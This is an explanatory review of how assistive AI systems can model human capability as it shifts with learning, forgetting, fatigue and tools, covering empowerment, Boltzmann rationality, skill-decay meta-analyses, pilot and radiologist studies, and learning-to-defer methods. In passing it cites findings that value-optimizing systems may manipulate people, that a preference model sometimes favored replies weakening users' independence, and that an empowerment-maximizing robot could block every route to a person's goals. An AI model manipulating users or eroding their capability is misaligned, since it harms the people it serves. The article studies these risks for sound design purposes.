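# Modeling human capabilities that shift with learning, fatigue, tools and context

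## What human capability means and why it does not stand still

Modeling human capability means estimating what a person is able to do, usually so that a machine working with them can decide when to help and when not to. Tutoring software needs such an estimate to pick the next exercise. Shared-control systems, which blend a pilot's steering with a computer's, also need one, as do AI assistants that write code or draft documents for people who may later have to work without them. The estimation is difficult because abilities change as people learn and forget, tire and recover, and switch tools and workplaces. Statisticians call a quantity that changes over time in this way nonstationary, and old observations of it become poor evidence about the present.

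### Capability, performance and preference

Suppose a bookkeeper reconciles a company's accounts by checking its ledger against its bank statements and tracking down every difference. With her accounting program but no AI assistant, she gets 70% of accounts right. With an AI assistant that proposes matches and flags odd entries, she gets 95% right.

Her capability for this goal is how reliably she could achieve it if she tried, in a given state and with given tools and help, so she has several capabilities. The 70% is her unaided capability, meaning without the assistant but still with the accounting program. The 95% is her aided capability, which is a property of her and the assistant together.

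Performance is the result observed on one occasion, and it depends on luck and effort as well as capability. If she does 20 accounts alone, 14 correct is the most likely score, but she could easily get 12 or 16 without any change in her ability. If she rushes through them on a Friday afternoon, she may get 10 right even though she is still as able to get 14. Preference is also separate from capability. She may dislike the work so much that she never chooses to do it, but her capability is still how well she would do it if she did.

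*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a formula for the "if" in this definition. A goal scores 1 in any state where it already holds and 0 in a final state where it does not. In every other state, its score is the expected score one step later, multiplied by a discount slightly below 1. This score, calculated backwards from the end, is the person's chance of reaching the goal, reduced for delay. With a discount of 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in three steps scores about 0.97. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also allows a discount of exactly 1, which makes the score simply the probability of success, like the bookkeeper's 70%.

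The idea resembles the older capability approach to welfare, which Heitzig and Potham name as their inspiration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines capabilities as what people can do or be if they choose, and "conversion factors" as the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn a resource into an achievement. An AI assistant is one such resource, and what the bookkeeper gets out of it depends on conversion factors such as whether she can tell a bad suggestion from a good one.

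Philosophers also distinguish a general ability from the ability to exercise it here and now. The bookkeeper cannot reconcile any accounts on a train without her laptop, but she still has the skill. Capability as defined above is the here-and-now kind, so it can disappear and return within a minute.

### Why protect what people can do

Much of the research on assistance leaves all this aside and has the assistant work out what the person wants and help bring it about. Several groups have come to distrust this approach. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), who train coding assistants, point out in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that human values may not fit into a numerical reward, that they may change over time, and that a system optimizing for them may end up manipulating people.

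Asking people what they like may not solve the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a test of a preference model, which developers train to predict which of two replies people would favor. On 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that might weaken a user's independence, the model sometimes ranked such replies above harmless alternatives. A likely reason is that preference data records how satisfied people are in the moment but contains little information about how repeated exchanges of this kind affect them.

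Inferring a person's goal can go wrong even when nobody is manipulating anyone. In a small simulation from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks too heavy for them to move. A helper could move the blocks but did not know which square the person was trying to reach. One version of the helper kept a list of candidate goals and updated its guesses from the person's moves. When the list held only two squares and the true goal was one of them, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when the list left out the true goal, and to 50% when it included every square. In the failures, the helper was mistaken or unsure about the goal and pushed a block onto it. The person then waited beside the block until time ran out, giving the helper no further clue.

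Another version of the helper ignored goals and tried to widen the range of situations the person could bring about. With its help, the person reached the goal every time, though more slowly, in 4.8 steps. Inference therefore worked better where the list was short and correct, but much worse elsewhere.

This approach rests on the claim that what a person can do is easier to model correctly than what they want. Heitzig and Potham believe that a machine can robustly infer "structural" facts, such as which states of the world are possible, which actions are open to a person and what tends to follow from each. Their system needs those facts and a model of how people would act given any particular goal, but it never has to form a belief about which goal someone actually holds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) requires even less, only that something in the environment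 counts as the person's action. In the grid, the helper assumed that the person could step into any free neighboring square, and the simulated person's ability to walk never changed with fatigue or practice.

### Empowerment, or influence in bits

Most of these proposals rest on a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a channel capacity, a term from the theory of communication. They treat the world as a noisy line with actions going in at one end and later states, as the actor can sense them, coming out at the other. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the actions could send down the line:

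E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is the later state, and p(a) is a way of choosing among actions. The mutual information I(A; S) is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum ranges over every possible p(a), so the result describes the person's potential influence, regardless of what they actually do.

If a panel has four buttons and each reliably produces a different outcome, someone pressing at random creates 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome (four equal possibilities). Knowing which button they pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons produce the same outcome, there is no uncertainty to remove and empowerment is 0. In general, when each action always leads to the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach. Unreliability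 reduces empowerment quickly. If each button produces its own outcome 70% of the time and each of the other three outcomes 10% of the time, empowerment drops to about 0.64 bits.

A person can have high empowerment but no capability to reach any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals, seven switches that are irrelevant to those goals, and three steps in which to act. A robot can either let the switches respond and block every route to the goals, or freeze the switches and open the routes. Under the first option, the person's empowerment is 9 bits and their capability is 0 for every goal. Empowerment falls to 3.7 bits under the second, but the person can attain whichever goal they choose. A robot that maximizes empowerment at that moment therefore chooses the first option.

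If the four-button panel is rewired so that each button produces the outcome printed on a different button, empowerment is still 2 bits because the user can still reach all four outcomes. But someone who trusts the labels will never get the outcome they want. Channel capacity is calculated as if the user knew the panel perfectly and made no slips, whereas capability depends on how the actual person would act. Estimating capability therefore requires a human model, which describes how someone acts given their goals, beliefs and skill.

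### The usual human model

The standard choice is Boltzmann rationality. It supposes that a person picks better actions more often, without always picking the best:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Q(a) measures how well action a serves the person's goal, and β, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly that quality influences their choice. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choice is completely random when β = 0, and as β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option. If we treat each of the bookkeeper's accounts as a choice between a right and a wrong answer, with the right one worth one unit more, her 70% accuracy corresponds to a β of about 0.85. On the same scale, 50% accuracy, the rate expected from flipping a coin, corresponds to a β of 0, and 95% corresponds to about 2.9.

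The attraction is economy. One number stands for everything that separates a person from a perfect chooser, and with it a machine can make predictions in situations where it has never seen anybody act. But that number also absorbs skill, haste, tiredness and ignorance alike, and in the basic model it is a constant. (It also has meaning only relative to an assumed goal, which causes trouble when ability and goals both shift.)

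People have habits, but the Boltzmann model misses consistent errors because it treats each deviation as new random noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but we see them take route A four days in a row. Even when the goal is known to be getting to the office, the model still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because past choices don't affect its predictions.

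The same flaw would mislead anyone helping the bookkeeper. Her score of 70% could mean that she slips at random on three accounts in ten, or that three in ten contain a foreign-currency entry, which she always converts wrongly. A short lesson in exchange rates might raise her score to 100% in the second case, but random slips would need a different kind of help.

Laidlaw and Dragan fix the model by assigning probabilities to policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation, and updating them on what the person does. After a person takes route A for four days, their version predicts route A. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it predicted real players about as well as a model trained to imitate people, with far less data. But each policy is a fixed rule, so their version can represent a habit but not a person getting better or worse.

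Other work lets the quality of choice depend on circumstances. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the situation, so that a person can choose well in some situations and poorly in others. Methods that infer goals from behavior normally assume that people look all the way to the end of a task and choose almost optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) instead lets the number of steps they look ahead vary with the situation.

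*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) models change over time by making β rise with a latent skill, an unobserved level of ability between 0 and 1 that a coaching system estimates from what a learner does. Novices and experts in the model have the same goal, but a novice's choices are close to random, while an expert's cluster near the best action. A learner moves from novice toward expert by succeeding and failing at the task.

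A result in Heitzig and Potham on how many options to offer someone shows how much this matters for an assistant. They score a menu by how many goals the person can reliably attain from it. With their recommended setting, the best menu for a Boltzmann chooser has roughly e^β − 1 options, or about six when β is 2. If tiredness halves the person's β to 1, the best menu has about two options, and with the old six-option menu they would pick the one they wanted 35% of the time instead of 60%.

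### How fast capability changes

Human capability changes at different speeds depending on the cause. Changes in tools or surroundings, such as a program crashing, a colleague starting to talk or the light failing, affect it at once. Fatigue builds over minutes and hours and lifts with rest. Forgetting usually takes weeks or months without practice. Learning has the widest range, from an hour to many years, and its pace depends on the help people get. In a study by Wang and colleagues with 33 people learning to race simulated drones, average lap times fell by 27.9% after 40 minutes with the researchers' AI coach, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% under two other coaching methods.

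Now give the bookkeeper's assistant a single fixed estimate of her ability and let it plan her work. She does 40 accounts a day.

One morning the assistant's server is down. Anyone relying on the 95% figure expects two mistakes that day, but she makes about twelve. Pooling her records does not help. If the assistant was running for four in every five accounts, her overall accuracy is 90%, which is too low for her work with the assistant and too high for her work without it. If the accounting program fails as well, even the 70% she achieves without the assistant no longer applies, because she achieved it using that program.

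Or the estimate is her unaided 70%, which is accurate as a daily average, but she starts the morning at 80% and ends the shift at 60%. An assistant that uses the average will offer too much help at nine o'clock and too little at five, when she is twice as likely to make a mistake as she was that morning.

Then she takes three weeks off and comes back at 60%. If the assistant keeps a running average of her last 1,000 unaided accounts, 50 new ones move it only from 70% to 69.5%. An average of the last 50 would show the drop, but it would also swing by as much as 13 points either way by chance when nothing about her had changed.

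## How skill grows with practice and fades without it

An assistant could partly foresee the bookkeeper's drop from 70% to 60% after three weeks away, because skill rises with practice and falls with disuse in fairly regular ways. Psychologists have been measuring these changes for more than a century.

### Learning curves

On most tasks people speed up a great deal at first, and then less and less. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom argued that this speed-up follows a power law:

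T = B × N^(−α)

T is the time a person takes on the Nth attempt, B is the time they took on the first, and α sets how steeply the time falls. With α = 0.3, every tenfold increase in practice halves the time. Someone who needs 60 seconds for their first invoice needs 30 for the tenth, 15 for the hundredth and 7.5 for the thousandth.

In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported that an exponential curve describes individual people's improvement better than a power law does. On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, so gains shrink only because there is less left to gain. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) explains that the power law was an artifact of averaging over people.

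An example with two learners shows how this happens. In each session, one removes half of the time she could still save and the other removes a tenth. On average, the time left to save is 70% of the original after one session, then 53%, 43% and 36%. This average falls by 30% in the first session, 24% in the second, 19% in the third and 16% in the fourth. Its decline slows even though each person keeps learning at the same rate, because the fast learner has almost finished and the average increasingly reflects the slow one. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) gives a mathematical proof that averaging over people can produce power functions in this way.

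An assistant that relied on the average curve would misjudge both learners. After five sessions, 31% of the possible savings remain on the average curve, compared with 3% for the fast learner and 59% for the slow one.

Even the exponential is slightly too simple. *Refining the Law of Practice* found that a "delayed" exponential, in which a slow start comes before the rapid gains, fit the data better in most of the tasks it examined. People also change their methods partway through. A bookkeeper who starts recognizing recurring payments instead of looking each one up may speed up abruptly.

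### An equation for practice and decay

Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, combine learning and forgetting in one equation. For a single skill, without random fluctuations, it is:

dk/dt = a(1 − k) − Λk

Here k is latent skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full mastery), and dk/dt is how fast it changes. The rate of gain from practice, a, multiplies the skill still to be gained, which produces an exponential learning curve. The forgetting rate, Λ, multiplies current skill, so people with more skill lose more of it per week.

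If practice stops, a is 0 and skill declines exponentially:

k(t) = k(0) × e^(−Λt)

The half-life, the time in which half the skill disappears, is ln 2 / Λ. If Λ is 0.1 per week, the half-life is about 7 weeks.

With steady practice, skill settles at the level where gains and losses cancel out. Setting dk/dt to zero gives a(1 − k) = Λk, and therefore a = (a + Λ)k. The steady state is:

k* = a / (a + Λ)

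With Λ still at 0.1, a person whose practice gives a = 0.3 reaches a steady skill level of 0.75. If an assistant takes over enough of the work that a falls to 0.1, their skill settles at 0.5, even though they never stopped practicing. The decline is easy to miss because it is slow. Skill approaches its new level at the rate a + Λ, which is lower when a is lower, so dropping halfway from 0.75 to 0.5 takes 3.5 weeks, compared with 1.7 weeks to climb halfway to 0.75.

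High skill takes much more practice to maintain than moderate skill. Holding a skill at 0.9 requires a = 0.9, three times the value that holds it at 0.75. Kostanian and Beklaryan also assume diminishing returns within a session, so each extra hour raises a by less than the one before. If one hour produces half of the greatest possible effect, two hours produce three quarters of it and three hours produce 87.5%.

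Their full model covers many skills and allows for transfer, where practice at one skill also builds another. Suppose the bookkeeper no longer checks suppliers' statements herself, but reconciling bank accounts contributes 0.1 a week to that skill. Her skill with suppliers' statements then settles at 0.5 instead of fading to nothing. The model rules out harmful transfer by assumption, which is convenient but not always realistic, since someone who learns a second keyboard layout may start to mistype on the first.

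### Spacing and relearning

Experiments since the late nineteenth century have often found that people remember more when they spread their practice out than when they do the same amount in one session. This holds for word lists and for skills such as video games and mirror tracing, in which people draw while watching their hand in a mirror.

The equation predicts the opposite. Suppose each session closes half of the remaining gap to full mastery. Two sessions on one day take a beginner to 0.75, which decays to 0.28 ten weeks later. If the sessions are a week apart, skill falls from 0.50 to 0.45 before the second session raises it to 0.73, and ten weeks after that it is 0.27. In this model, forgetting between sessions lowers skill and brings no later benefit. To reproduce the benefit of spacing, the model would need a forgetting rate that falls after well-spaced practice.

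The equation also underestimates how quickly people relearn a lost skill. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites early studies in which people regained a lost motor skill in far fewer attempts than they had needed to learn it. An adult who gets back on a bicycle after years away may wobble at first but soon rides smoothly. In the equation, however, future progress depends only on the current value of k, so a lapsed cyclist and a novice with the same k improve at the same pace. With a = 0.3, a complete beginner needs 6.8 weeks to reach 0.7. Someone who once had 0.75 and has lost half of it still needs 5 weeks, a modest reduction.

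### How much people lose

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. Overall, scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations, so the average person after the break did about as well as someone at the 17th percentile had done at the end of training.

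Tatel later repeated the analysis on studies from the same era, but included only skills with a physical component. The table gives the change for each length of disuse, with the number of results in parentheses. Tatel's column covers only accuracy measures.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues | Tatel |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | +0.02 (3) | in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
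| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Each row comes from different studies with different tasks, and some rows rest on very few results, so neither column is a forgetting curve. If we read the numbers from Arthur and colleagues as one, we would wrongly conclude that people recover between the second week and the third month. The mix of tasks may also explain the large gap between the columns in the first week, since Tatel notes that several studies in the older analysis had people memorize nonsense syllables. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 effects, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and likewise no clear linear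 relationship with the length of disuse.

Arthur and colleagues found that skill declined considerably more on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75). They excluded studies in which people rehearsed mentally during the break, so this gap may be narrower for people who keep thinking about their work. Speed declined much less than accuracy (−0.32 versus −1.00).

Other contrasts are less certain. Tasks with a fixed sequence, such as preflight checks, showed less loss than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target, although earlier experiments had found the reverse. In Tatel's larger data set, the type of task made no difference to accuracy, but continuous tasks held up better on measures that combined speed and accuracy.

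To work out what share of a skill is gone, we need to compare the loss in standard deviations with the gain from training, which Tatel also estimated. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of this work, reports that people who rarely use a physical skill lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months.

The Λ of 0.1 used above is therefore high for skills of this kind. If we treat 6.5 months as a half-life, Λ is about 0.025 a week. A person with a = 0.3 then settles at 0.92, and one with a = 0.1 at 0.80, so cutting practice to a third lowers the skill level far less than it did with Λ at 0.1.

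Even these estimates may be too optimistic. In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 results, people did better after the break than before it. Most of those breaks lasted a week or less, but 122 were longer. Tatel suspects that relearning during the test hides some of the loss. If a golfer's first putt misses by two feet and the next nine stop within inches of the hole, the average of all ten looks fine. A poor first attempt matters more in CPR, because the rescuer may not get nine more.

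People's accuracy declined more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, when they had a few chances to perform the skill during the break.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

For most of their working lives, airline pilots use machines that do tasks they once learned to do themselves. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator with and without various automatic systems. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. All had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practiced it even occasionally, and none practiced navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

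The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. While flying the arrival by hand on basic instruments, they went off course in 1 of 48 assignments, missed their speed by more than 10 knots in 7 and missed their altitude by more than 300 feet in 5. With the autopilot on, the counts were 0, 4 and 1, not a statistically significant difference. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown versions of that maneuver, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

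The thinking that manual flight requires held up less well. When the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, nearly all remembered how to operate the equipment, with 15 of the 16 able to tune it and 15 able to fly to the beacon. But four did not set the final approach course, seven misplaced the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

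The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced instrument faults. Pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but only 9 of 16 worked out that the heading indicator was faulty, and 12 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude.

An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills only if they follow along while the computer navigates. But the study had just 16 participants and this result is a correlation, so there could be other explanations. For example, pilots who were never good at navigation may be more likely to let their minds wander.

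A more basic limitation is that the study had no record of the same pilots' earlier performance and no comparison group that flew without automation, so it found weaknesses but could not measure a decline. Casner and colleagues do describe an older experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. The difference between physical and cognitive tasks in the meta-analysis is consistent with these results.

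### What a single skill number hides

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model people who hand over more work to an AI when its results beat their own. They represent skill by one number, which they call an analytical simplification. For pilots, a single number can hide a large difference between skills. Suppose a pilot starts at 0.9 in both hand control and navigation, with forgetting rates of 0.01 and 0.1 a week. After 20 weeks without practice, hand control is at 0.74 and navigation at 0.12. An assistant that used their average, 0.43, would interfere too much with the controls and offer too little help with the route.

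An assistant that estimated skill only from what it could observe might do even worse. While the computer navigated, the assistant would see only how the pilot handled the controls, and it would rate the pilot's skill at 0.74 until the computer failed.

A single score can also mix up speed and accuracy. Among the studies that measured both, Tatel found a correlation of only 0.16 between changes in speed and changes in accuracy. If the bookkeeper returns from leave and still gets 70% of accounts right but takes twice as long over each, a record of her accuracy will show no loss.

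The number also leaves out a person's history. A trainee and a bookkeeper returning after five years may both score 0.4 today, but the bookkeeper may need only a few days of practice while the trainee needs months. An assistant could separately estimate how well the person knows each component of a skill now and how well they once knew it. Each component would then need its own forgetting rate, though, and ordinary work records probably aren't enough to estimate even one.

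## How fatigue changes ability within a day, and how a system can allow for it

A bookkeeper might get 80% of accounts right at nine in the morning but only 60% at five in the afternoon because she is tired. She hasn't forgotten anything, and she will recover most of her accuracy by the next morning. How quickly she recovers depends on whether she has been awake too long or has only been doing the same task too long.

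### Sleep pressure and the body clock

The standard account of alertness is the two-process model, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. The other is the body clock, which raises and lowers alertness over about 24 hours whether or not the person has slept. Alertness is high when the clock's signal to stay awake is strong and sleep pressure is low.

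A widely used version from 1984 puts sleep pressure S on a scale from 0 to 1, with t in hours:

Awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S(0)) × e^(−t/18.2)

Asleep: S(t) = S(0) × e^(−t/4.2)

Someone who sleeps eight hours a night wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.09 and goes to bed with 0.62. If they sleep only four hours, they wake with 0.24, because most of the drop happens in the first half of the night. If they stay up for 24 hours, the pressure reaches 0.76.

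During the day the body clock's signal strengthens and offsets much of the growing pressure to sleep. The signal is weakest shortly before dawn, when a night worker has also been awake for many hours. The model therefore predicts fairly small changes in performance by day and a steep drop at night. Laboratory results broadly agree. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) report in *Fatigue in radiology* that performance on most tasks improves over the day and declines at night, perhaps with a dip after lunch. If a rested bookkeeper loses 20 points during office hours, something other than sleep pressure and the body clock is probably contributing too.

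### Long tasks and rest

In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer ships and aircraft the longer they watched their screens. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in 1948 by having volunteers watch a clock-like hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It largely disappeared when Mackworth let people rest for half an hour between half-hour spells of watching.

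There is less evidence about breaks in real jobs. Scott and Gale, in *How much is enough*, compared the habits of 451 British mammogram readers with their scores on a set of difficult cases, and found that the breaks they usually took made no difference to their scores. But the readers reported these habits in a questionnaire about everyday work, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a break affects the next hour's reading.

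### Less able, less willing or more cautious

A tired person may do worse because they can't do better or because the effort no longer seems worth it. Only the first is a loss of capability. In a 2015 experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues, people's performance on a demanding memory task declined over two hours but recovered when the experimenters raised the rewards. However, Horne and Pettitt found in 1985 that cash rewards kept people's vigilance near normal through a first night without sleep but had stopped helping by the third day.

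This distinction matters when a system keeps a long-term record of what a person can do, but not when it decides who should handle the next case, since that depends only on the answer the person would actually give. Making the distinction requires an experiment that varies the incentive.

Tiredness can also change how much evidence people demand. A mammogram reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers they catch, and their specificity is the share of healthy women they correctly clear. Suppose a reader has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 80%, then grows more reluctant to recall anyone for further tests. If sensitivity drops to 66% for this reason alone, specificity rises to about 88.5% under the usual bell-curve model of detection. The reader misses more cancers but can tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before.

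### How much worse radiologists get

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a drop in radiologists' specificity from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The figures match the original study, in which Alshabibi and colleagues analyzed workshop readings by 197 radiologists. But they omit the later hours, when specificity was back at 81.39% between 2 and 4 p.m. and then fell to 73.95% after 4 p.m. Time of day had no significant effect on the share of lesions found or on a combined measure of accuracy. The team used existing timestamps and did not assign people to hours, so other differences between the sessions could explain the pattern.

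Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, state that radiologists' correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings, citing Cowley and Gale (1997), *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*. This figure is harder to confirm, because the abstract of the 1997 study contains neither number. It reports no significant effect of time of day, but a decrease in performance after 70 or 80 minutes of reading. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, in *The time course of cancer detection performance*, consider the result consistent with a rising threshold for recall. If they are right, a fall from 78% to 66% would reflect growing reluctance to recall patients at least as much as lost ability.

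The largest test of the vigilance decrement found no sign of it. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a randomized trial in English breast screening with more than a million women, in which two readers examined each batch of about 35 mammograms. Half of the pairs read the batch in the same order, and in the other half one reader went backwards so that their tired stretches would not coincide. If readers had been missing more cancers late in a batch, the second arrangement should have caught more overall, but detection was the same. According to CancerNetwork's report on the trial, the odds of finding a cancer were almost identical for the first case and the fortieth. Recalls became rarer later in the batch. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, found a similar pattern in 2.9 million Norwegian readings, with fewer true and false positives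 later in a batch.

However, a batch of 35 is short, and there is better evidence of harm from long days and nights. The first four rows below come from Taylor-Phillips and Stinton's review, and the last comes from AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*.

| Readers and task | Measure | Fresher | More tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 radiologists and residents, fractures, before and after a day's work | Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | 0.885 | 0.852 |
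| 22 residents, lung nodules, before and after a day's work | Accuracy | 79% | 75% |
| 12 radiologists, bone X-rays, by day and after a night shift | Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | 0.926 | 0.806 |
| 10 residents on long shifts, earlier hours and last two hours | Major discrepancies | 1% | 2% |
| 32 trainee specialists, body CT scans, by day and by night | Errors | 2% | 3% |

The night shift has by far the largest effect on accuracy, as the two-process model predicts. Experience may also protect people against fatigue. In the lung nodule study, 22 fully qualified radiologists did as well after work as before it.

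### The parole judges

The most famous claim about fatigue at work comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges whose day had two meal breaks. The judges ruled in favor of about 65% of prisoners at the start of each session. That share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges until they fall back on the easy choice of refusing.

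Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are usually refused, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favorable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce part of the decline even if they weren't tired. Others have argued that the effect is too big to be explained by hunger or fatigue, which would cause obvious chaos in ordinary life if they affected people this much.

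The critics have not ruled out fatigue as a factor, but fatigue alone is very unlikely to explain a fall from 65% to almost nothing. Nobody knows which prisoners should have gone free, so the data can show that the judges' decisions changed but not whether their accuracy did.

A similar study in medicine found a far smaller effect. Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, examined 35,004 readings by 26 radiologists. Average suspicion scores, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.005 an hour, or 0.05 over ten hours.

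### Learning to defer

Even a modest decline can change who should handle a case. Learning to defer is a method for making that choice automatically:

1. The system estimates the probability of each possible answer to a case. The highest of these is its own chance of being right.
2. It estimates the chance that the person would be right on the same case.
3. If the person's chance is at least as high as its own, it hands the case over. Otherwise it answers.

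Developers train such a system on cases with known answers, together with the person's answers to them. They add "hand over" to the system's list of possible answers. Training on each case raises the score of the correct answer, and also raises the score of "hand over" if the person got the case right. In use, the system picks the option with the highest score.

Most versions assume that the person never changes. Mou and colleagues give the rule for a person who does. Hand over case x at time t if:

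P_t(person is right | x) ≥ max over y of P(y | x)

Here y is a possible answer, and the right-hand side is the system's confidence in its best answer. Only the left-hand side depends on time, because the cases are no harder in the afternoon.

Suppose a system has 75% confidence in its answer on each of 100 cases, and a person's accuracy falls steadily from 78% on the first case to 66% on the last, or about 0.12 percentage points per case. The person's accuracy is 75.1% on the 25th case and just under 75% on the 26th, so the system should give the person the first 25 cases and do the rest itself.

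The team then gets 75.4% right. A fixed rule based on the person's fresh accuracy of 78% would give them all the work and get 72% right. One based on their average accuracy of 72% would leave all the work to the system and get 75% right. Allowing for fatigue raises accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the first rule but only 0.4 over the second. The gain is larger when the person is much more accurate than the system at the start of the day and much less accurate at the end.

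Counting correct answers is also a crude measure when some errors do more harm than others. If 1% of the women have cancer, the share of correct decisions by the mammogram reader who became more cautious rises from 80% to 88%, because the reader clears more of the healthy women, who far outnumber those with cancer. A system that counted correct answers would give this reader more cases just as they began to miss more cancers. Weighting a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm would avoid this.

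### Three ways to follow a tiring person

Zhang and colleagues have the system count the cases it has handed over and predict accuracy from the count. Their curve rises during a short warm-up to a peak, and then falls:

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here n is the number of cases the person has done, m is the number at which the decline is half complete, and k is its steepness. With a peak of 95%, a floor of 50%, k = 0.09 and m = 50, accuracy is 91% after 25 cases, 72.5% after 50 and 54% after 75.

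Each case tires the person a little, so whether the system should hand one over depends on the cases still to come. In the example above, suppose the system's confidence is 75% on the first 30 cases but only 60% on the other 70. If it hands the first 25 to the person, the team gains about 0.4 correct answers. But the person then starts the hard cases 3 points less accurate, which loses the team about 2.1 correct answers. Zhang and colleagues address this by training the system with reinforcement learning. It works through many simulated sessions and receives a reward for every correct final answer, with a penalty if it hands over more or less than a chosen share of cases.

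They tested the method on four image collections, including colon tissue and everyday photographs. Averaged over every possible share of the work given to the person, it was 0.9 to 3.0 points more accurate than the best rival. On the everyday photographs, when both methods had trained on the fatigue pattern in question, the lead was 5.0 points for people who tired fast and 0.8 points for people who hardly tired. All of these people were simulated by a program that drew their answers from the curve and made every image equally hard for them. Even the test that used the 78% to 66% decline applied it to simulated readers of colon images.

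Mou and colleagues model how ability changes over a session without assuming a curve. One of their systems learns a separate rule for each position in the session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case and is also told whether the person's most recent known result was right or wrong.

Their main test used photographs of ten kinds of object and the records of three real annotators whose accuracy had drifted. When simulated people followed those records, both systems beat an ordinary one by 0.9 to 3.5 points. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could be chance. The replay is the best evidence that any of the three methods works with real people. But the annotators had labeled every image themselves, so the researchers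 could not test whether they would have tired less if a system had taken some of the work.

The recent results mattered little. Without them, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points, because it had already learned when each person usually got worse. They helped more when the person departed from that pattern, by as much as 0.58 points during an unexpected drop of 15 points.

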